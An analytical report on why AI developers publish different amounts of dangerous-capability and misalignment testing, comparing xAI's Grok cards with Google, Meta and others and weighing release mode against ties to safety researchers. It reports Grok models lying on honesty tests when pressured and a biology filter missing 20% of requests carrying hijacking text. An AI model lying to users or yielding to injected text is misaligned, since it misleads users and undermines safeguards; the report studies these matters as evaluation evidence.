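Google hasn't published the number of training tokens, but 54 trillion would be unusually large for a model this small. Gemma 4 therefore probably falls below the threshold, while the Gemini flagships almost certainly exceed it. A closed model of Gemma's size would also fall below it, so this explanation doesn't depend on whether the weights are open.

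The Gemma report is some of the best evidence for the release-mode explanation, because Google's ties are the same for Gemma and Gemini. But OpenAI also has strong ties and published far more about gpt-oss, so open release doesn't force a well-connected developer to report this little. Open release is also a reason to favour capability tests over tests of refusals, and Google's report doesn't reflect this. Gemma may matter less to Google than Gemini does, and get less of its safety staff's time. Dangerous-capability results for a closed Google model about as capable as Gemma 4 would help separate these explanations.

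### xAI's ties to safety researchers

xAI's ties are harder to describe than Google's. Its founder, Elon Musk, has publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for stricter regulation, as Fortune (2025) notes. When xAI launched in 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. It signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) draws on practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

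Despite these links, xAI has no visible safety team, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of ongoing work there on existential risk. Its founder and a prominent adviser have warned of AI's dangers, but the company apparently has few people whose job is to test for them.

The adviser's influence may show in the choice of tests. Hendrycks co-wrote four of the benchmarks in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025): the virology test, the hazardous-knowledge test, the main honesty test, and a test of whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. This is weak evidence, because all four are public and other developers use some of them.

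### What the Grok cards contain

Fortune reported in July 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4, like earlier versions, without publishing any safety testing. The Grok 4 card is dated 20 August. Criticism may have hurried the card's publication, but it didn't determine the main tests, because xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) had already named the virology and hazardous-knowledge benchmarks in February.

The table gives the main dangerous-capability results, in percentages, for three models. It draws on the Grok 4 card, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*.

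| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.6 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 60 | 61 | 67.4 | 22 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 87 | 87 | 90.0 | 61 |
| Errors in laboratory procedures | 47 | 37 | – | 38 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 83 | 84 | 85.3 | 43 |
| Cyber knowledge | 79 | 84 | 90.1 | – |
| Cybench hacking challenges | 43 | 39 | – | – |
| CyberGym, on reproducing real software flaws | – | – | 79.7 | – |

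The virology scores for Grok 4 and 4.1 cover only questions without images, so Grok 4.6's slightly higher score may partly reflect a different set of questions.

xAI removed safeguards before running these capability tests. The first two cards don't explain what this involved. For Grok 4, many of the safeguards were instructions and filters added around the model, which are easy to switch off. It's unclear whether xAI also undid the refusal training, as a developer would to make a true helpful-only variant.

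The results affected xAI's safeguards. The company described biology as the "area of highest concern" for Grok 4 and added filters for biological and chemical weapons. For Grok 4.1 it introduced a stronger filter. In xAI's tests, this filter missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the request included text designed to hijack the model.

xAI did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities in Grok 4. Its reasons were that governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials. Google, by contrast, had specialists put open-ended questions about both to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

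xAI's tests of misalignment are also narrower than Google's. xAI measured how often Grok contradicted its own beliefs when a prompt pressured it to lie, and how readily it agreed with a user's mistakes. Neither test measures whether the model can evade oversight. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the honesty questions and Grok 4.1 on 49%, although xAI writes that honesty training reduced lying in the later model. Grok 4.6 lied on only 1.9%, but xAI had by then stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, so this figure isn't comparable with the earlier two.

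### Tests of AI research without a risk assessment

The cards for Grok 4 and 4.1 contain no tests of automated AI research. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, lists weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation as the dual-use capabilities it assesses, and also leaves out AI research. The Future of Life Institute criticised the omission in July 2026, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

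xAI had started to publish such results by the time the criticism appeared. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section called "R&D Enablement", and the Grok 4.6 card expands it. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1% on a set of tasks from the daily work of xAI's engineers, such as debugging training runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 52.6%. xAI also asked an earlier version of the model to make its own chat service faster. In five hours it tried 297 changes and proposed seven. Three are now in use, and together they speed up the reading of prompts by 3.1% and the writing of answers by 1.5%.

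OpenAI and Google treat AI's ability to speed up its own development as a possible danger, because it could improve faster than people can check it. xAI presents this ability as a selling point. In the section, xAI says such progress will help produce more capable models and sets no level at which it would become a concern. Like the CyberGym score Z.ai published for GLM-5, the results are useful to outsiders but don't amount to a dangerous-capability evaluation.

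In the biology section of the Grok 4.6 card, xAI states that the model falls below risk thresholds and would give limited help to someone already trained, but the section doesn't give the thresholds as numbers. Grok 4.6 scored about three times as high as human experts on virology troubleshooting, so a reader would want to know what score would have exceeded the limit. The Future of Life Institute had already complained that no procedure at xAI connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment.

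xAI says it gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and that they confirmed its cyber results. It doesn't name them in the card. It has also publicised biology tests by an outside company, LatchBio. In that post, SpaceXAI describes the harm from refusing routine biological work as "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". A company with this view has a reason to measure refusals of harmless requests as carefully as dangerous capabilities.

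### Weaker and older Grok models

xAI's smaller closed models bear on the question of whether Google left tests out because Gemma 4 was weak. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports the same tests as for Grok 4, except those on political bias, persuasion and sycophancy. xAI found that the model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4 and concluded that it posed a low risk. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published the next month, covers dual-use capabilities too.

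xAI therefore tested weaker models and used the results to show that they were weaker. Most of its tests were public, automated benchmarks, which Google could easily have run on Gemma 4. The comparison doesn't prove that openness stopped Google from reporting them, since the companies differ in many other ways, but it shows that a model's weakness needn't prevent a developer from publishing such results.

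xAI has also released the weights of older models. It published Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2 in August 2025, within days of the date on the Grok 4 card. It published no dangerous-capability results with either. At first sight this looks like a company that tests its closed models and neglects its open ones.

But xAI hadn't published safety tests for these models when they were closed, so releasing their weights didn't reduce its reporting. Grok 2 was a year old by then and well behind the best open-weight models, which gave xAI a reasonable marginal-risk argument, though it didn't make one. It would be a better test if xAI published the weights of a model that already has a model card, such as Grok 4. An attacker could then remove the biology filters that xAI added because of its test results, and xAI would have to explain why the model was still safe to release.

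xAI's record shows that a developer without a visible safety team can publish dangerous-capability results, at least for closed models. The ties explanation does better on the content of the tests. xAI relied heavily on public benchmarks, came late to AI research and never treated it as a risk, while Google designed some of its own cyber challenges and used specialists to probe Gemini on weapons. Both companies were testing closed flagships, so release mode can't account for that difference. Google's larger staff and longer experience might account for it as well as its ties.

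## How much of the gap release mode can explain

Developers with strong ties to safety researchers report more testing than other developers, and part of that gap remains when we compare only developers with the same release mode. Based on the July 2026 evidence, about 59% of the gap remains if we classify Alibaba as a closed developer, and about 18% if we classify it as an open one. How to interpret the remaining gap depends on why developers publish weights.

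### When to compare like with like

Statisticians call this kind of comparison adjusting for release mode. It can make an estimate of the effect of ties more or less accurate. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) advise analysts to block every path that misleadingly links a supposed cause to an outcome, but not the paths through which the cause has its effect. Release mode could lie on either kind of path.

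#### Business strategy shapes both ties and testing

A strategy built on open models could produce weak ties as well as open release. If publishing weights also reduces testing, then weak ties and little testing will go together even if ties have no effect:

ties ← business strategy → release mode → testing

Adjusting for release mode is correct here, even though the confounder is strictly the developer's strategy. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a variable on the path between a confounder and the outcome can remove the distortion as well as adjusting for the confounder itself. The adjustment is incomplete if strategy also affects testing in other ways, for example by leaving less money for safety staff.

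#### Ties shape release mode

Release mode is a mediator if ties to safety researchers lead founders to keep their weights closed:

ties → release mode → testing

Adjusting for release mode now removes part of the effect we want to measure, which Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. The adjusted figure can still answer a narrower question, namely how much ties would change testing if release mode stayed the same. But even this answer is wrong if something unmeasured affects both release mode and testing, such as how strong the model is:

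ties → release mode ← strength of the model → testing

Cinelli and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. Babies of smokers are more likely to die than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. If a non-smoker's baby is small, there must be another cause, such as malnutrition, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking. So the reversal probably doesn't mean that smoking protects small babies.

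Similarly, a company with weak ties that keeps its flagship closed probably has some other reason, such as a model strong enough to sell. A strong model also gives the company more to test for. Meta and xAI may be in this position. If so, closed developers with weak ties test more than companies with weak ties normally would, and comparing only closed developers understates the importance of ties.

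#### Test results shape release mode

A company might also test its model first and keep the weights closed because of what it finds:

ties → testing → release mode

Testing could have led Meta to keep Muse Spark closed, though Meta probably had other reasons. When testing influences release mode, adjusting for release mode is a mistake, because some companies are in the closed group only because they tested.

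Cinelli and colleagues describe historians who use army records to study men's heights in the nineteenth century. Taller men may have had better opportunities than the army, so the records can distort estimates of how childhood nutrition affected height. Looking only at closed models could distort estimates of the effect of ties for the same reason, because the outcome partly determines which cases we see.

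The adjusted comparison would still correctly show no gap if ties had no effect on testing and nothing else distorted the comparison. A gap among closed developers would therefore be evidence that ties matter, but its size would be a poor measure of how much.

### A calculation from the 2026 Index

The table counts how many of four areas each developer reported testing for its flagship model in the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. The areas are biology and chemistry, cyberattack, AI research, and misalignment. For this calculation, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind count as having strong ties, and the other six don't.

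| Developer | Strong ties | Flagship | Areas reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | closed | 4 |
| OpenAI | yes | closed | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | closed | 4 |
| Meta | no | closed | 4 |
| xAI | no | closed | 3 |
| Alibaba | no | closed | 0 |
| DeepSeek | no | open-weight | 0 |
| Z.ai | no | open-weight | 0 |
| Mistral | no | open-weight | 0 |

Across all nine developers, the gap between those with strong ties and the rest is

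4 − (4 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 4 − 7/6 ≈ 2.83 areas

Among developers with closed flagships, it is

4 − (4 + 3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 4 − 7/3 ≈ 1.67 areas

Adjusting for release mode therefore reduces the gap by 1.17 areas, or about 41%. The same calculation isn't possible for open-weight flagships, because no developer with strong ties has an open-weight flagship.

These figures mean different things under different causal structures, even if nothing else distorts the comparison. If business strategy shapes both ties and release mode, the effect of ties is 1.67 and the other 1.17 is a distortion. If ties shape release mode, the effect of ties is the full 2.83, of which 1.17 works through release mode. If test results shape release mode, 1.67 isn't a reliable measure of any effect. The Index's nine rows fit all three structures, so we can't use the Index to choose between them.

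The sample is also very small, at nine companies. Four of the nine reported every area. If ties made no difference and chance alone decided which three companies had strong ones, the probability that all three would be among those four is 4/84, or about 5%. Among the six closed developers alone, it is 4/20, or 20%, so chance could easily produce a gap like the adjusted one.

### Why Alibaba's label matters so much

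If Alibaba counts as an open-weight developer, the gap among closed developers becomes

4 − (4 + 3) ÷ 2 = 0.5 areas

If Alibaba is classed as open-weight, adjusting for release mode removes about 82% of the original gap. This one label matters so much because only three developers without strong ties were originally classed as closed. They reported four, three and zero areas, and the zero was Alibaba's. The remaining gap of 0.5 areas comes from one blank entry, xAI's for AI research, averaged over two companies. The probability of getting such a result by chance rises to 4/10.

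Qwen 3.5 Max, the flagship in the Index, is correctly labeled closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba hadn't published the weights of its top models since late 2025. *Qwen Max*, a page on an unofficial website, also says nobody can download the Max models, and lists a March 2026 preview of Qwen 3.5 Max among them.

But another Alibaba model of the same generation would have been harder to label as open or closed. In February 2026, Alibaba (2026) published the weights of a model with 397 billion parameters and said it was also called Qwen3.5-Plus. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* lists the version on Alibaba's own service as closed. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a Qwen researcher explaining that this is a hosted version of the same model, with room for longer inputs and built-in search and code tools. Both labels are defensible, since anyone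 can download the model but not the service around it.

Alibaba has since changed how it releases its flagship. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the company offered the weights of Qwen3.8-Max under a custom licence and had not yet published a technical report or model card. If the next edition of the Index covers this model, Alibaba will move to the open-weight group, and the share of the gap that release mode seems to explain could double even if no company changes its testing.

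### Other ways to code the same evidence

The four areas used here are the ones the Future of Life Institute prioritizes in its definition of the indicator. The institute's notes also cover a fifth area, manipulation, such as influencing voters. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests for manipulation, OpenAI and Meta didn't, and the notes list xAI's tests under misalignment.

Several other choices are debatable:

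- Meta has hired people with links to safety research since 2025, so it could count as having strong ties.
- xAI could too, because of its founder and its adviser.
- xAI assigned no risk level to Grok 4.1, so a strict coder might give it no credit for its results.
- Z.ai gets no credit above for GLM-5's CyberGym score, but a lenient coder might count it.

The table changes one choice at a time.

| Coding | Gap, all nine | Gap, closed only | Gap, closed only, with Alibaba as open |
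|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.83 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Manipulation added as a fifth area | 3.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Meta has strong ties | 3.40 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| xAI has strong ties | 2.95 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| xAI gets no credit | 3.33 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Z.ai gets credit for CyberGym | 2.67 | 1.67 | 0.50 |

Adjusting for release mode shrinks the gap in every row, and moving Alibaba shrinks it further. The results otherwise vary widely. Closed developers with strong ties report slightly less than those without them under one coding, but two more areas under another.

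The count also doesn't measure how thorough the tests were. OpenAI and xAI each get one point for biology and chemistry. But the Future of Life Institute lists nine sources of evidence for GPT-5.5, including two outside evaluations and a public contest to break its safeguards, while xAI's evidence for Grok 4.1 is mostly scores on existing question sets. A measure of depth would probably widen the gaps among closed developers, leaving less for release mode to explain.

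### Cases beyond the flagships

The Index leaves out many of the most informative releases because they weren't flagships or came out at a different time. The next table adds them, again counting areas out of four. It has a middle row for xAI and for Meta after mid-2025, whose ties are hard to classify.

| Ties | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Claude Opus 4.7 (4), GPT-5.5 (4), Gemini 3.1 Pro (4) | gpt-oss (3), Gemma 4 (0) |
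| Mixed or growing | Muse Spark (4), Grok 4.1 (3) | Code World Model (3), Muse Glimmer (1), Grok 2 (0) |
| Weaker | Qwen 3.5 Max (0), Mistral Medium 3 (0) | Llama 3 (2), Llama 4 (1), GLM-5.3 (1), Mistral Large 4 (1), DeepSeek V4 (0), GLM-5 (0), Mistral Large 3 (0) |

In these counts, Code World Model gets credit for misalignment testing because Meta published an honesty test, and xAI gets the same credit for a similar test. Muse Glimmer gets one point because Meta tested only its chemistry and biology skills and inferred the other ratings. Llama 4 gets one point because Meta briefly described its cyber tests, although it gave no results.

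Two of the combinations are almost empty. The combination of strong ties and open release has two entries, neither of them a flagship. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in three areas and Google reported none for Gemma 4, so the average of 1.5 describes neither model. Anthropic has no entry here because the institute lists no Anthropic model with published weights.

The group with weak ties and closed release also has only two entries, both zero. Several of the open-weight entries beside them are above zero, so closing a model evidently isn't enough to produce testing.

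The closed models have higher counts in the upper two rows, which fits the idea that release mode affects only companies with some inclination to test. But the closed models in both rows were also much more capable than most of the open ones. To separate the effect of release mode from that of capability, we would need a frontier open-weight model from a developer with strong ties, and no such developer has released one.

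### What each part of the explanation predicts

If removable safeguards, marginal risk or outside testing influences a developer, it should change what the developer tests and publishes in a recognisable way.

| Reason | What a developer should do | Who did | Who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can remove safeguards | test capabilities without safeguards, try malicious fine-tuning, and put less effort into refusal tests | OpenAI (gpt-oss); Mistral (Large 4), without reported malicious fine-tuning | Google (Gemma 4) and Alibaba (Qwen 2.5), which reported content-safety or refusal tests |
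| Other models may be as dangerous | compare the model with those already available, and test more if it is the strongest | OpenAI (gpt-oss), Meta (Code World Model and Muse Glimmer) | DeepSeek (V4), Z.ai (GLM-5.2) |
| Outsiders can test the model | give testers early access, and check the risks that they are likely to miss | Z.ai (GLM-5.3) and Mistral (Large 4), for cyber | DeepSeek (V4), Z.ai (GLM-5.2) |

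Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, but most of the developers that report testing capabilities without safeguards make closed models. For their 2026 flagships, Anthropic and Meta tested helpful-only variants, and xAI tested with safeguards removed. OpenAI gave outside researchers versions with fewer refusals. In its notes on how developers try to draw out dangerous capabilities, the Future of Life Institute found no comparable testing for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 or Mistral Large 3.

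The marginal-risk argument fits Meta's 2025 and 2026 releases well, because Meta published the comparison, but not GLM-5.2, because Z.ai reported no cyber results for what was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time.

If outsiders test open-weight models, developers could reasonably concentrate on the risks that outsiders neglect. Governments have mostly tested for cyberattack capabilities, so under this division of labour open-weight developers would concentrate on biology, automated AI research and loss of control. Z.ai and Mistral instead published cyber results first, which suggests that they weren't trying to fill gaps left by outsiders. A simpler explanation is that their models had gained new hacking skills.

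None of the three reasons alone explains why a developer would publish no test results. A developer that argued that safeguards can be removed would publish capability tests, and one that argued from marginal risk would publish a comparison. One that relied on outsiders would at least name the testers it had helped. To explain why a developer published nothing, we have to assume something more, such as that it would release the model whatever it found, can't afford the tests, or keeps its results private. Each of these could also be true of a company with closed models.

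#### Counting the blanks

The Index count gives a rough idea of how much of the gap these reasons could explain. The six developers without strong ties reported seven of a possible 24 areas. That leaves 17 blanks, an average of 2.83 per developer, which is the gap. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral account for 12 of the blanks, Alibaba for four and xAI for one.

| Assumption | Blanks that release mode explains | Share of the gap |
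|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developers would have reported all four areas if closed | 12 of 17 | 71% |
| They would have reported as much as the average closed developer without strong ties | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| Open release justifies leaving out AI research and misalignment, but not biology or cyber | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| Open release justifies leaving out one area, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss | 3 of 17 | 18% |

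The top row is an upper limit if release mode affects only the model a company is releasing. It is implausible because it assumes DeepSeek would test like Anthropic if it stopped publishing weights. The next row is the adjusted comparison from earlier.

The lower two rows show how much of the gap open release would excuse, rather than how much it causes. Their standards come from what developers of open-weight models have done. Meta, for example, covered both biology and cyber for Code World Model, a small research model. If DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had done the same for their flagships, six of the 17 blanks would have been filled, and the three reasons do little to explain those six.

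If Alibaba's four blanks come from habits formed on its open models, the upper limit rises to 16 of 17.

### What else differs between open and closed developers

Several other differences go along with release mode, and adjusting for release mode alone can't separate them from it.

The two groups of developers also differ by country. The three with strong ties are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, based in Britain with an American parent, while the three with open-weight flagships are Chinese or French. Binding rules in China require security assessments before a service launches, and according to the Future of Life Institute, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how companies should do them. Chinese companies may therefore do a lot of unpublished testing for regulators. But without a binding national rule on frontier risks, these assessments may not cover weapons or loss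 of control.

A developer well behind the frontier has less dangerous capability to find in its models, whether they are open or closed. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that open-weight models were five to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. The institute chose companies partly by their position on the Arena leaderboard in April 2026. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment.

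Z.ai told the institute that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI listed separate teams or projects for dangerous-capability evaluations, alignment evaluations and several other kinds of safety research. A team the size of Z.ai's could run public benchmarks, but it would struggle to match OpenAI's tests while also keeping the product safe.

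**Disclosure habits.** A company that publishes little about anything would leave blanks in the Index even if it tested thoroughly.

Some of these differences could themselves result from ties or release mode. A company that sells access to a closed model may earn more and so have more to spend on testing, which would make resources a mediator. Adjusting for everything on the list would then repeat the mistake of removing part of the effect. It would also be impossible with nine companies, because there would be almost as many variables as cases.

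### A better study

A better study would treat each release as a separate case, instead of each company. Alibaba's label would stop being a problem, because Qwen 3.5 Max would count as closed and Qwen3.8-Max as open-weight. Meta would contribute at least seven cases rather than one. For each release, researchers would record:

- whether people could download the weights on the first day, later or never
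- how capable the model was compared with the best open-weight and closed models on that date
- the developer's ties before the release, measured by staff, funding, advisers and public commitments, but not by outside testing
- the laws that applied to the release
- which areas the developer tested, how thoroughly, and when
- which results it published, and when
- when it decided whether to publish the weights.

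Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one would be especially useful if the same company released both at about the same time and they had similar capabilities. Country, staff and disclosure habits would then be nearly constant. A model released both ways, such as Mistral's Large 4, would be even better. Researchers could check which tests the company added between the two releases.

Comparisons like these can't detect habits that affect all of a company's releases. To detect those habits, researchers would need companies that change their usual release mode, as Meta did in 2026. If testing changes with the first release in the new mode, release mode probably matters directly, but if it changes gradually over several releases, habits are the more likely explanation. Researchers would also have to rule out a change in staff at the same time, which is difficult in Meta's case.

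The dates of release announcements and tests would help show whether release mode affected testing or testing affected release mode. A developer that announced an open release before it began testing can't have chosen that release mode because of the results. If a developer planned to publish the weights and withdrew the plan after a bad result, that would be a clear case of testing affecting release mode.

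The study would also need to separate the tests a developer ran from those it published:

share of areas published = share tested × share of tested areas that the developer publishes

Suppose one company tests all four areas and publishes results for one, while another tests only one area and publishes the results. Both publish results for 25% of the areas, but the first has a problem with disclosure and the second with testing. The reasons connected with open release could help explain the second company's low share but would explain little of the first's.

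Evidence on unpublished tests is hard to get, but researchers could ask developers in confidence which areas they tested, without asking for the results. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has a written policy of informing regulators if testing shows that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. Regulators may therefore know about some results that the public doesn't.

Audits required by an Illinois law, SB 315, could provide a further source of evidence. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will see unredacted versions of the safety documents that the law requires developers to publish, along with any other material it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit, which researchers could compare with what the developer reported when it released the model.
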